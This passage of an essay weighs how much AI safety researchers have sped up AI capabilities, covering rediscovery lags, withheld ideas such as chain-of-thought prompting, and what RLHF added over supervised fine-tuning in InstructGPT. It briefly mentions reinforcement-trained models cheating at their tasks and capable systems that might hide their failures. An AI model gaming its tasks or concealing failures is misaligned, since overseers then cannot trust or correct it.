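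### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active affected their fields. They compared the subfields in which these scientists had published with similar subfields that had no such death, covering 34,218 subfields in all.

After a scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the scientist's subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. Their contribution kept growing, and after five years it fully made up for the loss. The number of their papers that reached the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, much more than their total output did.

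The newcomers made contributions of comparable or greater value, but they drew on different earlier work and took the subfields in new directions. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone had the ideas the dead scientists would have had. That may not matter for estimating time saved, because a field can do without a particular idea if another brings the same capability at about the same time.

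Five years is a long time in AI, though, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. They also found that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a living leader in a field. A safety researcher who dominates a small area may be keeping out the people who would otherwise replace her. If so, a lag estimated from the number of people now working there would be too long.

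### Lags in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually post papers online as soon as they finish them, so some near-simultaneous discoveries are easy to date. In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. Danilo Rezende and two colleagues at DeepMind posted essentially the same method about four weeks later. If Kingma and Welling had worked on something else, the field would have had the method at most a month later.

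Other methods were little used for years after they were published. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. The models attracted little attention until 2020, when Jonathan Ho and two colleagues showed that one could compete with the best image generators. Between those dates, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon arrived at a closely related method by a different route.

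The rediscovery lag lasts until someone else would have both found an idea and used it. If the original diffusion paper had never appeared and someone else had published the idea in 2018, the models that people used might have arrived at about the same time. Finding an idea several years before anyone else saves no time if it then goes unused until there are faster chips, more data or someone willing to make it work. In that case, the researcher who turns the neglected idea into a working system may save more time than the one who first had it.

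These examples have the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's list. They are famous because the methods succeeded, and we can't list useful training methods that nobody has thought of yet. Still, they show that lags in machine learning range from weeks to years, so a single figure for the whole field would be misleading. An estimate for RLHF has to start with who else was working on human feedback at the time.

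### Whether AI follows a set path

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further and argue that the course of technology is more or less fixed. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In their account, technologies form a tree that nobody designed, in which each depends on earlier ones. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, often in several places. For example, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for making aluminium on different continents in 1886. Societies that had been separated for over 10,000 years, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, developed many of the same things, including irrigation, currency and professional armies.

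They accept that societies can restrain a technology when something else does the job nearly as well. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal and gas. But nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. AI that replaces workers entirely would bring such large advantages, they argue, that someone will certainly build it. In their one estimate from AI, they infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

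Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about where technology is heading, time saved depends on when it arrives, and they say themselves that people can delay or hasten the inevitable. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help accelerate it. A two-year gap between the necessary chips and GPT-4 is short in the history of technology, but an idea with a two-year lag and a 2% share saves two weeks, which is a lot by the standards of this dispute.

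Their historical comparison is also far too coarse. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it did in Mesoamerica. The fact that both regions invented it supports the view that complex societies tend to develop writing, but it gives no reason to expect two AI companies to find the same training method in the same year. GPT-4 also needed ideas about network design and training as well as chips. If safety-minded researchers had found some of those ideas early, their work would partly explain why the gap was only two years.

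Other critics reject the claim about the destination. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) disputes total determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the argument leaves out agency, including the possibility that humanity becomes better at acting together. A more intentional civilisation could choose its path through the tech tree. Kulveit's objection is important for governments and the AI industry as a whole, but less relevant to one researcher's paper. How soon someone else finds her idea depends on what other researchers are likely to do over the next few years, and they may not coordinate any better by then.

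### AI agents that do research

AI agents can add more searchers and make each one faster. If they make rediscovery ten times as fast, a one-year lag shrinks to about five weeks, and an idea with a 2% share saves about 17 hours instead of a week. But progress would probably also be faster by then, so 17 hours might contain as much progress as several days do now.

The lag should shrink most for well-known questions whose answers a computer can check, since a company can set thousands of agents to work on one and quickly discard the failures. Testing a new method for training large models may still have to wait for chips. If nobody has thought of the question, more agents help only if someone directs a few towards unfashionable subjects or lets them choose their own. Agents built on the same model may tend to try the same approaches, in which case a thousand of them would try a much narrower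 range than a thousand people with different training.

Agents can also make it harder to tell whether a second discovery was independent. Suppose a company's agents solve a well-known problem in a few days, just before a mathematician publishes a similar solution. If the two efforts were independent, the lag was very short. But if the company chose its method after hearing about the mathematician's work, those few days are only the time agents need once they know which approach is promising, and finding that approach may be most of the work. Potter had the same difficulty with vulcanised rubber. Thomas Hancock developed a process for making it, but apparently only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so Potter couldn't treat Hancock's success as evidence that vulcanised rubber would have appeared without Goodyear.

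Even if nothing leaked, two groups that consulted the same model might not be fully independent, because the model could have pointed both in the same direction. People are also more likely to hear about cases where two groups reached similar results, so a few examples would be weak evidence of how often that happens. A better test would train a model only on text from before a known discovery, give it the question and record how long it takes to find the answer. This would still not measure how long it takes somebody to think of the question.

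## Why safety researchers' insights might be hard to replace

An idea can stay undiscovered for a long time if nobody is asking the question that leads to it. For many years, few people outside AI safety thought seriously about how a machine as capable as a person would behave, so safety researchers may have had ideas that the rest of the field would have been slow to reach.

In the 2021 question session, someone replied to Christiano that if safety researchers are broadly right about AI risk, they are also right about some things that the rest of the field gets wrong, and so may contribute as much as a far larger group. Later discussions attribute this reply to Beth Barnes, who went on to found METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

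### Why the argument assumes that safety researchers are right

It is fair to assume that safety researchers are right about the risk when estimating their influence, because the harm from speeding up AI depends on the same assumption. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the safety community is right. If it is, her insights bring AI forward by ten days, and if it isn't, by an hour. On average, she brings AI forward by about three days. But she should mainly consider the ten days, because AI's earlier arrival does little harm if it isn't dangerous.

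She has to make the same assumption when she estimates the benefits of her work. If the community is right, her safety work is worth more than it is on average, because there is a real danger for it to reduce. The assumption therefore counts against her work only if it increases her effect on capabilities by more than it increases the value of her safety work.

Safety researchers would need a very large advantage in insight to matter against the whole field, but a modest one could matter inside a leading company. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, put the number of technical safety researchers at about 300 and the number of machine-learning researchers at 100,000 or more, a ratio of roughly one to 300. If each safety researcher contributed as much to capabilities as m average researchers, the safety community's share of progress would be m/(m + 300). To account for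 5% of progress, each would have to contribute as much as about 16 average researchers. The essay also counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. Those seven could account for 5% of the company's progress if each contributed as much as three average colleagues.

### Whether knowing the danger helps anyone build AI

Barnes's argument depends on safety researchers being right about things that help a company decide what to build. A researcher can correctly predict that an AI system will fail without knowing how to build a more capable one.

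Some safety researchers took the prospect of rapid AI progress seriously early on. Ngo's *What just happened?* says that Jan Leike argued in a 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years away, and that almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of its founders. Around 2018, Dario Amodei wrote a long unpublished document arguing that AI would keep improving if developers mostly added computing power. Both men expected AGI to have arrived by now, so Ngo calls their view directionally correct but literally wrong. Even so, a company could benefit commercially from betting on larger models without having the date right.

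However, people outside safety research also held this belief. Ngo says the closest published statements of it are Richard Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson" and an essay on scaling by the independent writer Gwern. He also says GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever.

Other people who took AGI seriously backed the wrong approach. DeepMind had a small, secretive AGI team that trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds, because the few people at DeepMind who were thinking hard about AGI believed it would need some kind of body. For a while they were developing a huge virtual world in which agents would hunt and eat one another, but Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. Meanwhile, the company paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models.

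The safety community disagreed about the course of AI as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected a much more sudden rise to superintelligence than Christiano did. Researchers at MIRI also tended to think that an AGI made with existing methods couldn't be aligned, while Christiano based his research on the possibility that it could. Ngo thinks Christiano has turned out to be right about the speed. Both camps believed AI was dangerous, so nobody could have used that belief to work out which camp was right about speed or alignment.

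So the inference from being right about risk to being right about AI's course is weak for any single researcher, but stronger for the community as a whole. If a hundred people take AGI seriously and try very different approaches, a few of them may find something important that people who dismiss AGI would never have tried. But the others may spend years on approaches that don't work, and any estimate of how much the group sped up AI has to include that effort.

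### Drawing the map that others follow

Ngo's version of the argument depends less on being right about risk. He worries about people who try to think for themselves about what advanced AI will look like, because he thinks they speed up the field by mapping out what comes next and, in many cases, by then working on it themselves. By contrast, *What just happened?* describes almost all capabilities researchers as steered by local incentives that keep them from seriously considering unconventional strategies.

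He was answering a commenter who thought this advantage had mostly disappeared. In 2008, when Yudkowsky was writing at length about AGI, so few people took it seriously that one person could account for much of the discussion. The commenter argued that the safety community did a fairly small fraction of all capabilities work, but a much larger fraction of the work by people who believed in AGI. Now that many researchers at the leading companies believe in it, persuading one more person to work on safety should speed up AI much less. If the number of people aiming at AGI grew from 200 to 10,000 while the number of safety researchers among them grew from 50 to 600, the safety researchers' share fell from 25% to 6%.

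Ngo replied that researchers can be willing to talk about AGI without thinking independently about it. He said many now discuss it because it has become socially acceptable, and he expects them to be much worse at imagining what comes next. For example, he said most machine-learning researchers, including those at OpenAI and DeepMind, still don't take superintelligence or self-improving AI seriously. He thinks people at Anthropic take both more seriously, and that this helped the company catch up from far behind. He also said Barnes underestimates how much METR contributes to acceleration.

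The distinction is reasonable, but the example is hard to use as evidence. Anthropic's founders had also built GPT-3, and the company raised a great deal of money, so we can't tell from its success how much their beliefs contributed. Working on superintelligence has also become respectable. Meta, for example, named its AI division after it in 2025. If Ngo is right, the advantage belongs to people whose thinking is a few years ahead of what is popular. In the past, many of those people were safety researchers, because few others had a reason to think about AGI, but that has probably become less true.

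New concepts also speed up a field only if researchers adopt them. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, argues that a new set of basic concepts rarely replaces an old one until experiments support it. Its example from physics is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which counted against the older view of space and time. The safety community had its arguments about AI agents long before there were capable agents to test them on. According to the reply, strong evidence came only after 2024, when developers were training language models heavily with reinforcement learning and some models began to cheat at their tasks.

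This makes it harder to say how much the ideas contributed to capabilities. The field's resistance suggests that others would have taken a long time to develop the same concepts. But while the field was ignoring those concepts, it wasn't building anything with them, so the dependence share was close to zero even though the rediscovery lag was long.

### Insights on agency

Ideas about agents are a good test, because safety researchers were studying agents well before companies sold any. The most theoretical of this work, called agent foundations, uses mathematics to study how an ideal agent would make decisions, reason about itself or cope with uncertainty. In 2016, for example, MIRI published logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Christiano said he sometimes found such work, especially logical induction,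 helpful in his thinking about reasoning systems, although he would have preferred research that attacked the alignment problem more directly. The published algorithm needs far too much computing power for practical use, so it has probably done almost nothing for capabilities.

Safety researchers have also tried to predict when training will produce a system that chooses its actions for their consequences. Christiano said in 2021 that people at MIRI had views on this that were hard to put into words and that nobody had written up well, if at all. He thought they had many unwritten ideas, but wasn't sure that these circulated much outside the organisation. If the ideas stayed inside MIRI, they couldn't have sped up anyone else's work, however original they were.

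Practical ideas for turning a language model into an agent are much more useful to a company. Early models answered without working anything out first, and they could not act and then see the result. Developers can give a model a scratchpad, which is space to write intermediate steps before it answers. They can also build a scaffold or harness, a program that runs the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses, shows it what happened and keeps notes. The clearest recorded cases of safety-minded people keeping an idea quiet involve ideas like these.

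### Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, a user gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Gwern explains in *NN Inner Monologue* that this helps because a model like GPT-3 has no separate working memory, so it can carry an intermediate result forward only by writing it down. Errors also compound, so a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem only 59% of the time. If writing out the steps raises the rate to 99% per step, it solves the problem 95% of the time. Gwern suggests that getting the same improvement from a larger model alone might take more than ten times the scale.

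According to *What just happened?*, Janus, a pseudonymous writer, knew about the technique more than a year before it became mainstream. Ngo believes Janus didn't publicise it widely for fear of accelerating capabilities. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work* describes how Janus began using GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and spent hundreds of hours with it.

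But many people besides Janus knew. Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020, when players of AI Dungeon and other early users noticed that GPT-3 failed at simple multiplication but often got it right if a fictional character worked through the problem step by step. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed this widely, and Gwern wrote about it on his website. The volunteer research group EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered it.

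Google researchers published a paper on scratchpads in November 2021 and the paper that named chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, so the research literature was 16 to 18 months behind the players. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper and treats the case as a warning for AI risk, because a model that was already public turned out to be much more capable than people had thought.

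People disagree about whether the delay mattered. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from early 2023, argues that the time between a small circle discovering the technique and the public learning about it "drastically slowed down progress". It cites the case as an example of how bringing out a model's unused abilities speeds up the field. Someone replied that people at AI companies had discussed the technique many times, and that it became popular roughly when models became good enough to use it. In this view, the delay barely affected when AGI would arrive, except possibly by delaying investment.

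Gwern's account partly supports both. He says the technique works only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and in 2020 GPT-3 was the only such model that many people could use. The idea could therefore contribute little to progress at first. But by 2023, developers routinely trained models on written-out reasoning, and he credits this with large gains in capability.

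If everyone knowing about the technique would have made 1% of the field's progress over those 18 months depend on it, the delay set the field back by about five and a half days. By the rough calculation in the first section, that would be worth about nine years of an average safety researcher's work. But one person's silence can't have caused all of that delay. Suppose ten people know an idea, and each has a 10% chance per year of publicising it well enough for the large companies to notice. The average wait is a year. If one of the ten keeps quiet, the wait rises to a little over 13 months, and with the same 1% share, her silence delays AI by about ten hours. Many more than ten people knew about chain-of-thought prompting, so Janus probably delayed AI by less than that.

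### Scratchpads and scaffolds in Prague

Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. In a comment on *What just happened?*, he recalled that at a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models lacked an equivalent of the pen and paper or whiteboard that people use to think. They also thought harnesses were an obvious idea, and had what he calls a broadly correct picture of why language models would be weak at agentic tasks and what to do about it. The ideas seemed like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to the theory of agents made up of other agents.

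Other people had already published much of this. The scratchpad paper was more than a year old. Gwern's bibliography includes ReAct, a 2022 method in which a language model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action, such as looking something up. At the end of March 2023, a developer released Auto-GPT, a popular program that gave GPT-4 a goal and let it set its own subtasks. Others already had the general idea of a scaffold, so the group gained no time by keeping quiet about it.

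The group's explanation of why agents would fail may have been more original. Auto-GPT and similar programs were unreliable, and OpenAI did not release o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, until September 2024. If Kulveit's group understood the remedy in early 2023, it could have been about a year and a half ahead of the first product. But companies work on a method for a long time before they release it. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI published in May 2023 and which is also in Gwern's bibliography, describes training a model to check each step of a mathematical argument. OpenAI was therefore working on better reasoning within months of the retreat, and might have learned little from a note from Prague. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper, so this may be another case in which one group of safety researchers would have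 replaced another.

### MIRI's unpublished research

MIRI went furthest in keeping ideas private. In 2018 it announced that, by default, it would not disclose the results of its new research. *What just happened?* attributes the policy to concern about capabilities externalities and praises the people involved for giving up prestige for their principles. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that the main line of this research had progressed more slowly than hoped and that it was moving away from that work.

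Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has since published the same ideas, so they can't use the policy to estimate a lag. The slow progress suggests that there may have been little for a company to use. But MIRI was judging the research by whether it would help with alignment, and a result that didn't help with alignment could still have commercial value.

| Withheld idea | When the group had it | When others published it | Lag |
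|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out reasoning (Janus) | 2020 or early 2021 | Online from July 2020; research papers from November 2021 | None among enthusiasts; up to 18 months in the research literature |
| Scratchpads and scaffolds (Prague) | Early 2023 | 2021 and 2022 | None |
| Why agents fail and how to fix it (Prague) | Early 2023 | Related papers in 2023; first product in September 2024 | Uncertain, at most about a year and a half |
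| MIRI's undisclosed research | From 2018 | Unknown | Unknown |

Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. Sam Marks argued in the same discussion that capabilities and alignment aren't naturally separate subjects, so anyone who studies one will often run into questions about the other. Some alignment researchers avoid capabilities questions, and others keep their work on them secret. He thinks both habits get in the way of good science. A researcher should therefore withhold an idea only if she has some reason to think others won't publish it soon. Otherwise she loses her colleagues' feedback and delays AI very little.

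### From having an idea to making it work

One reader of Kulveit's comment guessed that having an idea is a relatively small part of the difficulty of advancing capabilities. Another agreed, but only because most ideas turn out to be bad, and thought the guess was false for someone who has the right ideas.

If nineteen out of twenty promising ideas fail, an untested idea that would save ten days if it worked saves half a day on average. Kulveit was remembering ideas that later proved useful, and the same retreat may have produced others that didn't and that nobody has had reason to recall. A good idea that takes a team of engineers and thousands of chips to develop may save hardly any time until somebody makes it work, as with diffusion models in 2015. Chain-of-thought prompting is unusual because anyone with access to GPT-3 could test it in a few minutes, which made it quick to adopt but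 also easy for other people to find.

An idea saves a lot of time only if it is both useful and hard for others to find, perhaps because testing it is expensive and most people expect it to fail. Ideas about agents often meet only one of these conditions. Simple, obvious improvements may contribute a lot to progress, but other people soon find them. Abstract theories may take others decades to reach, but hardly any current progress depends on them.

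It is also hard to check who had an idea first if nobody published it. Kulveit complained that people get almost no credit for steps they didn't take. His group had trouble keeping staff and raising money for several years. He thinks that if it had openly investigated what language models could do, it might have grown, and its members might have become richer and more famous. Another participant agreed that such credit is hard to assign, since anyone can claim not to have done something.

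Somebody suggested that researchers could post hashes of ideas that might accelerate capabilities. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the hash, but anyone who later receives the text can repeat the calculation and confirm that the hashes match. A researcher could publish the hash today and reveal her idea once other people have found it, which would prove that she had it first.

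Another commenter considered doing this but decided it wasn't worth the effort. To prove that she had a good version of an idea, a researcher would have to write it up in detail and perhaps run experiments, even though she didn't intend to pursue it. A vague sentence such as "let the model think before it answers" would be easy to write but wouldn't show that she knew how to make the idea work. She could also post a hundred hashes and reveal only the three that turned out well.

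The scheme would be more useful for measuring lags than for giving credit. If fifty researchers recorded their ideas for a year and agreed to reveal all of them after five years, including the bad ones, others could count how many had worked and how long the field took to find them. Stories about Janus or the Prague retreat can't supply those numbers. Until somebody collects such data, researchers must rely on their own sense of what is obvious, which can make them feel more replaceable than they are, as it did the structural biologists. Barnes thought Christiano sometimes made this mistake about other machine-learning researchers. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* makes a similar criticism of his argument about RLHF, arguing that few people were working at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT.

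### If a theory of agency succeeds

Ngo blames safety researchers for advancing capabilities, but he also wants them to seek deep scientific understanding, and he is enthusiastic about agent foundations. A critic of an earlier essay in his series pointed out a tension between these positions. If science advances through new concepts, a successful theory of agency should help people build more capable agents as well as safer ones. Ngo acknowledged that this was an important gap in his argument. He said he had intuitions about why conceptual work helps alignment much more than capabilities, but still had to explain them properly. The tension is less serious for him than for some others, because he says in *What just happened?* that he isn't confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world.

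His intuition has a plausible defence. Companies can improve capabilities by trial and error, training models, measuring their performance and keeping whatever works. Ngo notes that AI has come much closer to AGI without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Trial and error is less reliable for alignment, because a capable system might hide its failures and even one failure might be unacceptable. In that case developers would need the theory for safety but not for capabilities, so its dependence share would be small.

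But people can make progress without a theory and still benefit from it later. Engineers built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theoretical limit on their efficiency in 1824, and Rudolf Diesel later drew on Carnot's work to design his own engine. MIRI's researchers seem to have expected something similar from their research. As Ngo understands it, the institute once hoped to build an AGI itself, based on agent foundations. If that had been possible, the theory would have been one of the largest capability contributions ever made.

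Others doubt that the theory will have much effect of any kind. One early contributor to agent foundations considers it an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems that companies are building now. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* couldn't name a breakthrough in alignment from MIRI in 25 years, and thought that companies would have strong commercial reasons to do practical safety work, such as detecting rogue behaviour, without the safety movement's help.

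Ngo has come to think that fields often take decades to recognise a breakthrough. A delay like that would keep a safety researcher's theory from speeding up capabilities in the meantime, but it would also keep the theory from making AI safer. Once AI companies understand the theory well enough to align their systems with it, they will probably understand it well enough to try it on other things. The researcher has to hope that it is much more useful for alignment than for capabilities. That is more likely if her result helps people predict when a trained system will pursue the wrong goal than if it tells them how to train a system that plans better.

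## What learning from human feedback added to language models

Companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) far more readily than they adopted theories of agency, and by the end of 2022 it was part of ChatGPT. Without RLHF, a company would have built its chatbot with the next best technique, which was mainly supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF added only its improvement over that technique. Critics often overstate its effect by comparing a chatbot with its base model, which a company without RLHF wouldn't have sold as a chatbot.

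Christiano thinks the difference RLHF made was small. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he wrote that imitation "works nearly as well", and that cruder techniques can fix many of the obvious problems. Habryka replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that supervised fine-tuning is simply worse.

### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by about 40 contractors.

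Next they collected comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number r. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

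where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model implies a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and the training algorithm changes the reward model more. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts.

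In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model to raise

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The starting model is the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If β is 0.1, the penalty for an answer that has become 100 times as likely is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates.

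If training found the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. With a β of 0.1, an answer whose reward is 1 higher than another's would become about 22,000 times more likely relative to it. Spread over a 100-word answer, that amounts to making each word only about 10% more likely.

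RLHF has two plausible advantages over imitation. First, people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. Second, a model that only imitates good answers gets no direct information about which of its own answers are bad, whereas a reward model can penalise them.

Learning from human feedback also took little computation. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. Either method took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, so computing power wouldn't have stopped a company from using either.

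### What the InstructGPT experiment compared

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to choose between answers to prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. The largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, did well against every alternative of the same size:

| Alternative to InstructGPT | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without further training | 85% |
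| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN, a set of academic language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0, a similar set | 79% |

The most useful comparison for estimating what RLHF added is with supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers. By the formula in the worked example above, a 73% preference is a difference of 1, and an 85% preference is a difference of about 1.7. On this scale, supervised fine-tuning delivered about 40% of the improvement over the original GPT-3, and RLHF added the other 60%. The scale is only rough. It would put GPT-3 with a good prompt slightly above the fine-tuned model, but the researchers ranked the fine-tuned model higher.

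The paper is better known for finding that labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites this result against Christiano's claim that supervised learning would have done about as well, and adds that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. He refers to the paper's first figure, which does measure all the models against a fine-tuned one, but the result he quotes is about GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. The paper reports the same result for GPT-3 when it is given a prompt with examples, but not for the fine-tuned model.

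The mistake matters because model size is a convenient measure of progress. If RLHF had let a small model beat a fine-tuned model 100 times larger, it would have replaced a hundredfold increase in scale companies would otherwise have needed. The experiment shows only that fine-tuning and RLHF together had that effect.

An earlier OpenAI experiment does compare the two methods across sizes. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. This is better evidence for Ngo's view, but the supervised model had learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written quickly for their own posts. Imitation works badly when the examples are mediocre, and a company that depended on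 it would have had a strong reason to pay for better ones.

InstructGPT's contractors wrote better examples, but the comparison still isn't quite fair to supervised fine-tuning, because RLHF used all the supervised model's training data plus rankings for 33,000 more prompts. Without RLHF, a company could have spent that labour on writing more answers, or on picking out the model's best answers and training it to imitate them. The 73% therefore probably overstates how much RLHF improves on supervised fine-tuning for the same amount of human work.

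Ngo reports a different problem in a footnote, raised by Beth Barnes. She thinks the result is probably overfitted, because OpenAI trained the model against labellers and then asked labellers to judge it. Ouyang and colleagues partly tested for this by hiring a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

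So InstructGPT hadn't just learned the tastes of particular contractors. But both groups of contractors came from the same hiring firms, and neither had written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. Paying customers might have seen a smaller or larger improvement. Ngo finds Barnes's caveat plausible but doesn't think it changes his point much.

Learning from human feedback mostly made the model a much more useful assistant, while its knowledge stayed roughly the same as GPT-3's. When a task required the model to stick to information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also lowered the model's scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training recovered most of the loss.

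### From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003

OpenAI later sold two models that allow a more direct comparison. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the company's short description of each. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on answers people had written and on the model's own answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 using PPO with a reward model, as in InstructGPT. Customers had text-davinci-002 by spring 2022, and text-davinci-003 came out a few days before ChatGPT.

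Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on nine kinds of language task, using 21 datasets. They found that text-davinci-003 was about as good as its predecessor on most tasks, but worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same. The finding about sentence meaning is shaky, because the paper also lists text-davinci-003 as the best of the models at that task when the prompt contains no examples. In one test, the models had to identify customers' opinions about particular features of a laptop. Without examples, text-davinci-002 was right 86% of the time and text-davinci-003 84%. With three examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 85% of the time and text-davinci-003 86%.

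Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes answers more humanlike but doesn't directly improve performance on the tasks they tested. However, they used at most 1,000 items per dataset for an older model and whole datasets for a newer one, and none of the tasks involved a long conversation. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that tests without hostile users can't show how profitable a model will be once such users try to make it misbehave.

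People who had used the models also disagreed. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one from there to text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model, so fine-tuning can't account for all of the first improvement. Another commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

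Even close observers had trouble telling which method OpenAI had used. Janus had written about text-davinci-002's tendency to keep giving the same few answers, and had attributed it to RLHF. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* corrects this, because Janus had since learned that OpenAI did not use RLHF on the model. If supervised fine-tuning can produce the behaviour that people consider typical of RLHF, the methods may have more similar effects than either side of the dispute tends to assume.

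The two models may also differ in ways unrelated to RLHF. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so text-davinci-003 may have had better data. A commenter suggested that OpenAI could also have improved its base model with a little extra pretraining. Either difference would make RLHF look more useful than it was.

Participants also disagreed about what counts as RLHF. One argued that repeatedly sampling answers, having people rate them and training the model on the best is already a kind of reinforcement learning. Others found this use of the term confusing, since the model only learns to imitate and never has a reward to maximise. If the broader definition is right, both models learned from human feedback, and comparing them measures only the value of adding a reward model and PPO. Removing human ratings altogether would have made a bigger difference.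 But asking people which answers they like is a much more obvious idea than the rest of the method, so somebody would probably have thought of it sooner.

### Chatbots with and without RLHF

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. He thinks it succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to its users, it was easy for the public to try, and few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Jan Leike also said that ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than earlier models and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

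Habryka answers that it would have been hard to write enough good dialogues. He thinks RLHF gives developers finer control, including over controversial statements, which he considers the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thinks their biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker. Another commenter suggested that the two methods differ only modestly at producing good answers but more at preventing bad ones. That would explain why standard tests show so little difference. It would also make RLHF more valuable to a large company afraid of embarrassment than to a user who asks for five answers and keeps the best.

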